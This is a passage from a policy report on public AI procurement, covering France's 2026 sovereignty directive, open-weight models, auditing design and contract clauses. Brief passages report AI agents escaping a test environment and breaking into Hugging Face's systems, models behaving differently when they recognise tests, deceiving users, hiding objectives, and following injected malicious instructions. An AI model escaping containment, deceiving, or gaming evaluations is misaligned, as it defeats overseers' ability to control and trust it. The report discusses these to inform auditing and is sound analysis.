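Getting support is another obstacle, as Linåker and Muto note for open-source software in general. It is shrinking for AI because more firms now run open models, or models from smaller developers, as a ready-to-use service. LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (September 2026) reported that the French cloud company Numspot planned to offer public bodies and regulated businesses a fully managed platform based on Mistral's models.

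Liability seems harder to solve. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promise, under certain conditions, to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. Licences for open models commonly disclaim warranties and most liability. A company that hosts open models can sell a similar promise, but a small one might not have the money to honour it.

Staff often use AI without consulting the purchasing office. In a survey of 1,867 French public employees between January and April 2026, 85% said they used AI tools from their employer, but 55% said they also used chatbots informally. A ministry can therefore buy the system it prefers while its staff still do much of their work with another.

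### Open, but from which country?

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A buyer that wants openness may therefore have to choose between a weaker model and one that breaks its rules on foreign control.

The seriousness of the conflict depends on how the buyer uses the model. A question typed into DeepSeek's own app goes to a company subject to Chinese law, but if a city downloads the weights and runs them on its own server, DeepSeek never receives the question. The city still has to worry about what the developer trained the model to do. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The center belongs to an administration that wants American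 AI to win, but its result is a good argument for testing any model before using it, because a rule about nationality would not reveal the same fault in an American model.

In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products, but it exempted the company's open models if buyers could inspect the code and ran them locally with no connection to DeepSeek.

American governments have been more restrictive in practice. Texas and several other states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices in early 2025. The final federal clause for AI contracts exempts only fully open models from the duty to pass on foreign-control terms, and the leading Chinese models don't qualify because their developers don't publish their training data. A federal contractor that wants open weights with the least trouble will choose an American model. Private companies aren't bound by these rules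 and can decide on price. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which he described as good, fast and cheap.

France worries about American control as well as Chinese. It handles this mainly through rules about the supplier and the servers. For sensitive data, the state requires cloud services with a SecNumCloud certificate, which its cybersecurity agency grants to services protected against foreign law. In September 2026 the government signed a pact with the French software industry to identify the state's needs and test products. According to DINUM's *Pacte Numérique et IA*, members must have their headquarters and industrial capacity in France and be free of foreign laws that reach beyond their own borders. A French company that publishes nothing about its model could join, but a German one that publishes everything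 could not. (Membership doesn't give a company privileged access to contracts.)

### France's 2026 directive

On April 8, 2026, the French government told every ministry, along with the public bodies it oversees, to write a plan by autumn for reducing its dependence on non-European technology. The plans had to cover AI, workstations, collaboration tools, antivirus software, databases, virtualisation and network equipment. DINUM, the state's central digital directorate, announced the order in *Souveraineté numérique* (2026) and said it would move its own computers from Windows to Linux. Only DINUM committed to Linux, so the headline of The Next Web's *France orders all government ministries to ditch Windows for Linux* overstated the order. The government had not yet set a numerical target.

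The largest AI deployment since then is L'Assistant, a chatbot that DINUM built on models from the French developer Mistral and runs on SecNumCloud servers. The government opened it to about a million state employees on June 16 (Boursorama's *Fonction publique*, 2026). The customs service has also worked with Mistral and the French cloud company Outscale to launch an assistant that answers questions about the new customs code (Le Monde Informatique's *Les douanes lancent un assistant IA avec Mistral et Outscale*). Mistral publishes the weights of some models and keeps others closed, so a contract with Mistral doesn't guarantee an open system.

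Other agencies have done more about openness. The tax authority chose open-source AI, and Inserm, the medical research institute, decided to develop its tools on its internal cloud. But the inquiry also found Claude, Copilot, Gemini and GPT widely used in several ministries and social security funds.

Under a decree of November 26, a new authority, Ariane, will replace DINUM on January 1, 2027, and Ariane's director will be able to make shared digital tools mandatory for the state's services. SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM* (2026) explains that a ministry can get a temporary exemption if the shared tool fails to meet its needs for security, confidentiality or availability. Quality isn't one of the listed grounds, so a ministry whose staff work faster with a foreign chatbot would have to argue that the shared one doesn't cover their needs at all. It isn't clear whether L'Assistant will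 be mandatory, because the director has not yet published the list of mandatory tools.

For programmers, the state has been more flexible. DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026), issued on December 3, lets agencies use commercial AI coding tools as a second choice, outside sensitive work, if they report their use to DINUM every six months. DINUM rejected a general ban because the state had no equivalent tool of its own and developers would have kept using commercial ones in secret, which some were already paying for themselves. The same rules require agencies to keep models and tools replaceable and to be able to develop software without AI. This portability requirement also applies to contractors, through their contracts when they use their own equipment.

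### Did it save money or help staff?

The government tested L'Assistant before its launch, with 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026, according to DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026). The government's press material emphasised that 75% of the employees found it useful for their jobs and 56% said they had cut their use of non-sovereign tools. Carbon, who writes for a free-market journal and would like a smaller state, pointed out in *L'État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* (2026) that in the government's own evaluation, 57% thought other generative AI met their needs better.

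These results are compatible. An approved tool can draw people away from ChatGPT even if they like ChatGPT more, because the approved tool is free to them and they don't have to hide using it. That is a success for confidentiality, but the state may still lose some productivity, which opinions about usefulness can't measure.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from large technology companies, criticised the April order more broadly. In *France's Digital Sovereignty Push Prioritizes Protectionism Over Productivity*, he objected that the government had published no productivity assessment, no model of the total cost and no threshold for reversing the switch if it went badly. He considers the policy a way to move spending to domestic firms. The lack of a threshold is a serious fault, because ministries could spend years on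 a poor product without anyone having to admit it.

Castro is less convincing on cost, because the existing products are expensive too. The state's purchases of Microsoft software in 2025 were 27% above their average for 2023 to 2025. The gendarmerie, which switched to open-source software years ago, spends only about €1 million a year on proprietary licences. But these figures are for ordinary software, and an open AI model needs expensive chips no matter who supplies it. By October 2026 the minister in charge, David Amiel, was considering limits on employees' use of AI because per-token charges were raising the bills (La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026)).

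The state has also made its AI more expensive than necessary. Three government inspectorates (IGF, IGAS et IGA, 2026) found that ministries were each developing their own tools for general tasks such as summarising and translating. Mandatory sharing could at least stop ministries from paying several times for the same thing. How much money will be available for AI is unclear. The prime minister promised €655 million in June, but Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, found no clear trace of it in the 2027 budget bill.

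*Free Software*, from the French free-software association April, made a different complaint. It noted that the announcement made in April never used the term "free software" and argued that no policy of autonomy can work without free software. This is a strong argument for AI. If Mistral raised its prices or an American company bought it, a ministry that had rented access to its models but did not have the weights would have to negotiate or stop using them.

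### Do developers open their models because buyers ask?

OpenAI's open-weight models are the best evidence that buyers can influence developers to publish weights. In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for an open-weight model and said he was looking forward to large companies and governments using it where they "prefer to run a model themselves". OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss, that August. But Altman had said two months before the announcement, days after DeepSeek released a strong open model, that OpenAI was on "the wrong side of history" about open source. Buyers had wanted to run their own models for years, so competition from DeepSeek better explains the timing. OpenAI also kept its most capable models closed.

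Other developers have said they release open models for reasons that have little to do with procurement. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business and that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that publishing earned the company respect and helped attract talented people. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 also encouraged open models, partly because they could become global standards, which would help the United States in its rivalry with China.

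Mistral announced a new open-weight model in June 2026, just as the French government's plans were drawing attention to the company (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »*). Mistral would probably have released another open model without those plans, because it had been publishing weights since 2023. Government contracts may help it afford to continue.

Public money has had a clearer effect on the openness of training data, but through grants and public research rather than procurement. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 with open weights, code and training data. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million in 2025 for the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. These funders paid for development, so they could make openness part of the project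 from the start. A city that rents a finished chatbot pays a tiny part of the model's cost and can't expect the same influence over how it is built.

Customers have had more success getting open interfaces. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free standard for connecting AI models to databases and other software. OpenAI adopted it four months later, and Altman explained that "people love MCP". OpenAI gave up little, since the standard made its products more useful, and developers benefited without any contract requiring it. A city can now connect its permit database once and use it with chatbots from several companies, although a shared interface alone doesn't make the chatbots easy to swap.

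## How can a buyer check that a product has changed?

When a vendor announces that its permit chatbot now keeps better logs or gives more accurate answers, the city needs a way to check the claim. How far it can trust a test depends on who does the testing, who pays the tester, what access the tester gets and what happens to the vendor if the product fails. A weakness in any one of these can make the test unreliable, even if the others are sound. For example, a skilled tester may go easy on a vendor that hires it every year, and an independent tester can't learn much if the vendor only shows it a demonstration.

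### Auditors and polluters in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay the tester comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire auditors, who visit three times a year and report pollution readings to the state regulator. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

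In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change how about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, were audited in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants a random auditor and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors.

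Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but rechecks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the reported readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining.

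About six months after the last audits, these plants polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This is a large difference, since a standard deviation for one common measure of water pollution was nearly seven times the legal limit. The estimate is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants that had kept the old system, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

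Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power over 70% of the time. For plants just over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. More honest reporting seems to have changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on it.

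### Would this work for AI?

AI assessors often have the same conflict of interest, because vendors choose and pay the firms that write their SOC 2 reports. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that audits of the leading AI developers could turn into "rubber stamping" if developers pay for them. They suggest looking into payment by insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy. Rechecks would be cheaper than in Gujarat, because a second tester could repeat a fifth of the questions in an afternoon without visiting a factory.

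Other parts of the design would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and they all measured the same pollutants in the same way. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced models, and many specialise in one type of risk. If a fund assigned them at random, an expert on biological weapons might have to test a model's ability to hack. Random assignment is more practical for a permit chatbot, because more people have the skills to test one. But two honest testers who asked different questions could report very different accuracy, so the fund would have to settle the method first.

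AI assessors depend on developers for access as well as money. An assessor that embarrasses a developer may get less access to that developer's next model, even if someone else pays for the assessment.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of their changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have done much without rechecks, because auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. A group of cities that set up a central fund but never rechecked the results might therefore see little benefit.

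### What does a tester need to see?

The access a tester needs depends on the claim being tested. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how many questions these auditors could ask and how much of the model's internal calculations the auditors could see.

In the first simulation, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Asking the model more questions reduced the error much more than seeing its internals did. This makes sense because unequal treatment shows up in the model's answers.

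In the second simulation, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. An auditor that saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, however many questions it asked. Seeing all the internal calculations raised its average score from 0.5, the score expected from guessing, to about 0.7 out of 1.

In the third simulation, the auditor had to recognise lies by four large language models. With 100 conversations and a view of one internal layer, it scored 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers. But even auditors with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on types of lie they hadn't trained on, so a buyer should be wary of anyone who offers to certify that a model never deceives its users. The first two simulations used tiny models, so their exact numbers won't carry over to a commercial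 chatbot.

For the claims that a city might care about, the access looks roughly like this:

| Vendor's claim | What a tester needs | What the tester could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers 90% of permit questions correctly | Queries to the live system, and logs of what residents ask | Rare but serious errors |
| It is as accurate in Spanish as in English | Several hundred queries in each language | Small differences |
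| We report every change of model | Logs that record the model version, and the same queries repeated over time | Changes that the vendor doesn't know about |
| We don't train on your data | Training records and staff interviews | Training runs that the vendor conceals |
| The model's developer follows its own safety rules | Internal test results, records of decisions and staff interviews | A determined cover-up |
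| The model has no hidden aims | Weights and training data | Behaviour that nobody thinks to look for |

Even the easier claims can take a lot of questions. If the chatbot is about 90% accurate in both languages, the standard error of the measured gap between them is:

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ questions per language)

With 200 questions in each language, this is three percentage points, so a gap of five could easily be chance. With 800, it is 1.5 points. The larger test would take more of the city's staff time but wouldn't require more access.

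Weights and training data matter most for checking claims about what a model might do in situations testers haven't tried. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, but a team that could only send the model questions did not.

Buyers should list the items they want instead of asking for a level of access by name, because the same name can mean different things. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an organisation that deploys another company's model typically has "grey-box" access, which covers the logs, the instructions given to the model and records of the tools it used. But in Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access means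 a partial view of the model's internal calculations. A vendor could promise the city grey-box access and then supply the kind the city didn't want. The city may not have the logs unless its contract provides for them.

Interviewing staff is part of a deeper and more expensive kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks querying a model and largely trusts what the company says about itself. At the second, the auditor spends months repeating some of the company's own tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff. This can reveal cherry-picked results and safety rules that nobody follows, but probably not a sophisticated fraud. The two highest levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought they were not yet feasible.

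### Secrets and supervised access

Vendors have some good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out its size and design. An evaluator who tests a version without safety restrictions could misuse it, and one who works for several companies might carry know-how between them. The vendor's experts also have to spend time supervising evaluators.

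Other industries deal with similar risks. A company considering buying a competitor often uses a "clean team" that can read the competitor's secrets but has no part in decisions where those secrets would give the company an unfair advantage. An AI developer could let auditors read documents in a supervised room, give them accounts that expire automatically, and record which files they open. It could also let them test the model's internals through an interface that doesn't give them access to the weights. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a more advanced method, in which secure hardware protects both the model and the auditor's questions. But according to Brundage and colleagues, that trial used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

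Supervised access can also be so narrow that it reveals little. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. A buyer that relies on an audit like this should find out who chose the questions.

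Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could bargain with developers, accepting less access in return for more queries or computing power. That should work for a claim about equal accuracy, but it wouldn't have helped the auditor in the second simulation, who needed to see inside the model.

Most of the secrecy objections hardly apply to a city with a permit chatbot. The city can check the chatbot's accuracy by asking it questions any resident could ask and by reading the city's own logs. Competitors can learn something about a model by asking it enough questions, but they could do that as ordinary customers.

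### Why a good result may not last

An AI product can change without the buyer noticing, whereas a certified building will have much the same walls next year, and anyone can compare an accessibility form with the product it describes. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker or compressed version when their servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluators. Even Gujarat's rechecks, typically ten days after the audit, might come too late for an AI model. The second tester should work on the same day as the first, or on a version that the vendor has agreed not to change.

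Test results also depend on how the system is configured. The same model can give different advice about a garage extension if the vendor changes its instructions, its safety filter or the city documents it searches. The city should therefore test the live system and record the settings along with the score.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen deliberately installed software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions only when it detected an official test. An AI model might change its behaviour without anyone planning it, because it learned in training what tests look like. This is a serious problem for tests of dangerous behaviour, which often involve unusual scenarios. It should matter less for a question about garden sheds, which looks much the same whether a tester or a resident asks it. The city can reduce the risk further by reusing real questions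 from its logs, with personal details removed, and sending them from ordinary accounts over several weeks.

### A renewal clause for a model that will change

A single test before signing is not enough, so the city needs the right to test again whenever the model changes. GSA's clause for federal AI contracts is a good starting point, but its 30-day trial of a major new version depends on the contractor's "reasonable efforts". The terms are even weaker if another company controls the model. According to Zava, the contractor then only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the new model once it is available.

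A real example shows how little time this can leave. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on November 30. For a chatbot built on that model, the dates would be:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| September 30 | Anthropic gives notice |
| October 7 | Last day for the chatbot's vendor to tell the city |
| October 31 | Last day to start a 30-day trial of the new version |
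| November 30 | The old model stops working |

If the vendor waits until October 7 to tell the city, it has 24 days to get its chatbot working on the new model, or the city will have to cut its trial short. (OpenAI planned to shut down its own evaluation tools on November 30 too, so a city would be wise to keep its test questions and results in its own files.)

A city could write a stricter version into its renewal:

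1. The vendor gives 60 days' notice before it replaces the model. If the model's developer gives less, the vendor forwards the developer's notice within two business days.
2. For at least 30 days before the switch, the city can use the new version with its own documents and settings while the old one is still running.
3. The city puts the same 400 questions to both versions, and staff mark the answers without knowing which version produced them.
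4. If the new version is clearly worse, the city can keep the old one for as long as it remains available, or leave and get back any fees it has paid in advance.

Suppose the old version answers 368 questions correctly and the new one 352. The new version got 30 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 14 right that the old one got wrong. The questions on which both did equally well don't affect the comparison:

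fall in accuracy = (30 − 14) ÷ 400 = 0.04

standard error = √(30 + 14) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.017

The fall is about 2.4 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur by chance in about two of every hundred such tests. If the city had used different questions for each version, the standard error would have been 0.021 and the result less clear. Staff should also read the 30 new errors, because ten wrong answers about fire exits would be a reason to reject the new version, while ten about opening hours would be a nuisance.

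The right to keep the old version is of little use if the developer is about to retire it. The city's main protection is then the right to leave, which it can use only if its records and test questions work with another product. Open weights would help, because a developer can't withdraw a model that the city's hosting firm has already downloaded.

The city should try out these rights during the pilot, as Zava recommends for private buyers. It could ask for a sample change notice, run a test on the live system and check that the results arrive in a usable form. Under the federal clause, when the contract ends, the vendor must also prove in writing that it has deleted the government's data, including any model weights it fine-tuned on that data. Agreeing on the form of that proof is easier before signing.

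### What should a false promise cost?

Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims to get federal money can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a vendor that ticks "yes" without checking could be liable. Employees, who often know about false statements that no outside tester would find, can also sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of what it recovers.

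According to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026), settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, and whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits. Security promises were a small part of this. ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* counts nine cybersecurity settlements that year, worth more than $52 million together, which is under 1% of the total. Some recent cases are:

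| Company | Settlement announced | Amount | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSE | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Waited almost a year to correct a security score that it knew was wrong |
| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold agencies gene-sequencing systems with security flaws for seven years |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Ran a lab doing military research without antivirus software |
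| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Gave itself a perfect security score when its true score was negative |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | One business unit didn't meet a defence contract's security rules |

An outside check can expose an inflated self-assessment. LOGZONE gave itself 110 out of 110, but government assessors found in 2024 that its score was negative, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). However, Alston & Bird date the alleged failures from May 2021, five years before the settlement. Honeywell's payment, reported in Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity*, is also unlikely to hurt a company its size much, though the publicity might.

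None of these five cases involved promises about AI. Illumina's is the closest because it concerned the product agencies bought rather than the contractor's own computers. A similar case against an AI vendor would need a promise specific enough to be false, such as "our chatbot scored 94% on the city's test on March 3." "Our chatbot is highly accurate" is probably too vague. Many states have their own false claims laws, and some cover cities, but a settlement can take five years, which is too long for a city with a one-year contract.

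The city can act much faster if it ties payment to an acceptance test. A 1984 payment clause in GSA's *General Services Administration Acquisition Manual* has the government pay for supplies "delivered and accepted", less any deductions in the contract. If a working log export would cost the chatbot's vendor $20,000 to build, the city could hold back $30,000 until it has exported a month of logs and opened them in another program. The vendor would then lose more by faking the feature than by building it, because the city is certain to try it. In the vendor model, the test raises q to nearly 1, so P can be modest.

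Holding back money can be hard on a small vendor that needs it to pay staff, and a disorganised city might take months to run the test. A fair contract would therefore set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which the city has to pay unless it has reported a failure. For a subscription, the city could hold back part of each quarter's fee and repeat the test before paying it, which would also give the vendor a reason to keep the feature working.

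The threat has to be one the city would carry out. FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High even though evidence was missing, partly because agencies already depended on it. A threat to withhold a tenth of the fee is more believable than a threat to switch off a chatbot that thousands of residents use.

### Can a small city afford to test?

A city can do the simplest tests itself. Writing 400 questions with reference answers might take ten minutes per question, and marking the 800 answers from two versions of the product might take two minutes per answer. That comes to about 93 hours, or $4,700 at $50 an hour. Later tests would cost less because staff could reuse many of the questions. This is affordable for a chatbot that costs $100,000 a year, but not for one that costs $5,000.

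Deeper audits are far beyond a small city's budget. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that their lowest level of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per audit and the next level $1 million or more. If the audit cost $400,000, the bill per city would be:

| Cities sharing the audit | Cost for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $400,000 |
| 50 | $8,000 |
| 500 | $800 |

Even if 50 cities split the cost of the audit, each would pay more for it than for its own test. Cities would do better to leave audits of the underlying model to a national body or a very large group and spend their own money on testing the chatbot's advice about local rules.

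They can still share much of that work. University libraries already pay consultants to test databases that they all use, and cities could do the same with the most popular chatbots. A shared fund could choose the testers, pay them and recheck a sample of their results, as in Gujarat. To stop vendors from preparing for the test questions, it could keep a bank of several thousand, draw a few hundred at random for each test and replace the ones it has used.

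Shared tests also have limits. Building codes differ, so a chatbot that does well in Portland may give bad advice in Tucson. Each city would still need perhaps a hundred questions about its own rules, and someone who knows the right answers. One careless tester could also mislead every member of a common fund. Energy Star strengthened its checks only after investigators showed how easily its officials accepted fake products. A fund for AI testing could check for careless testing from the start by occasionally sending its testers a chatbot with deliberate errors and seeing whether they find them.
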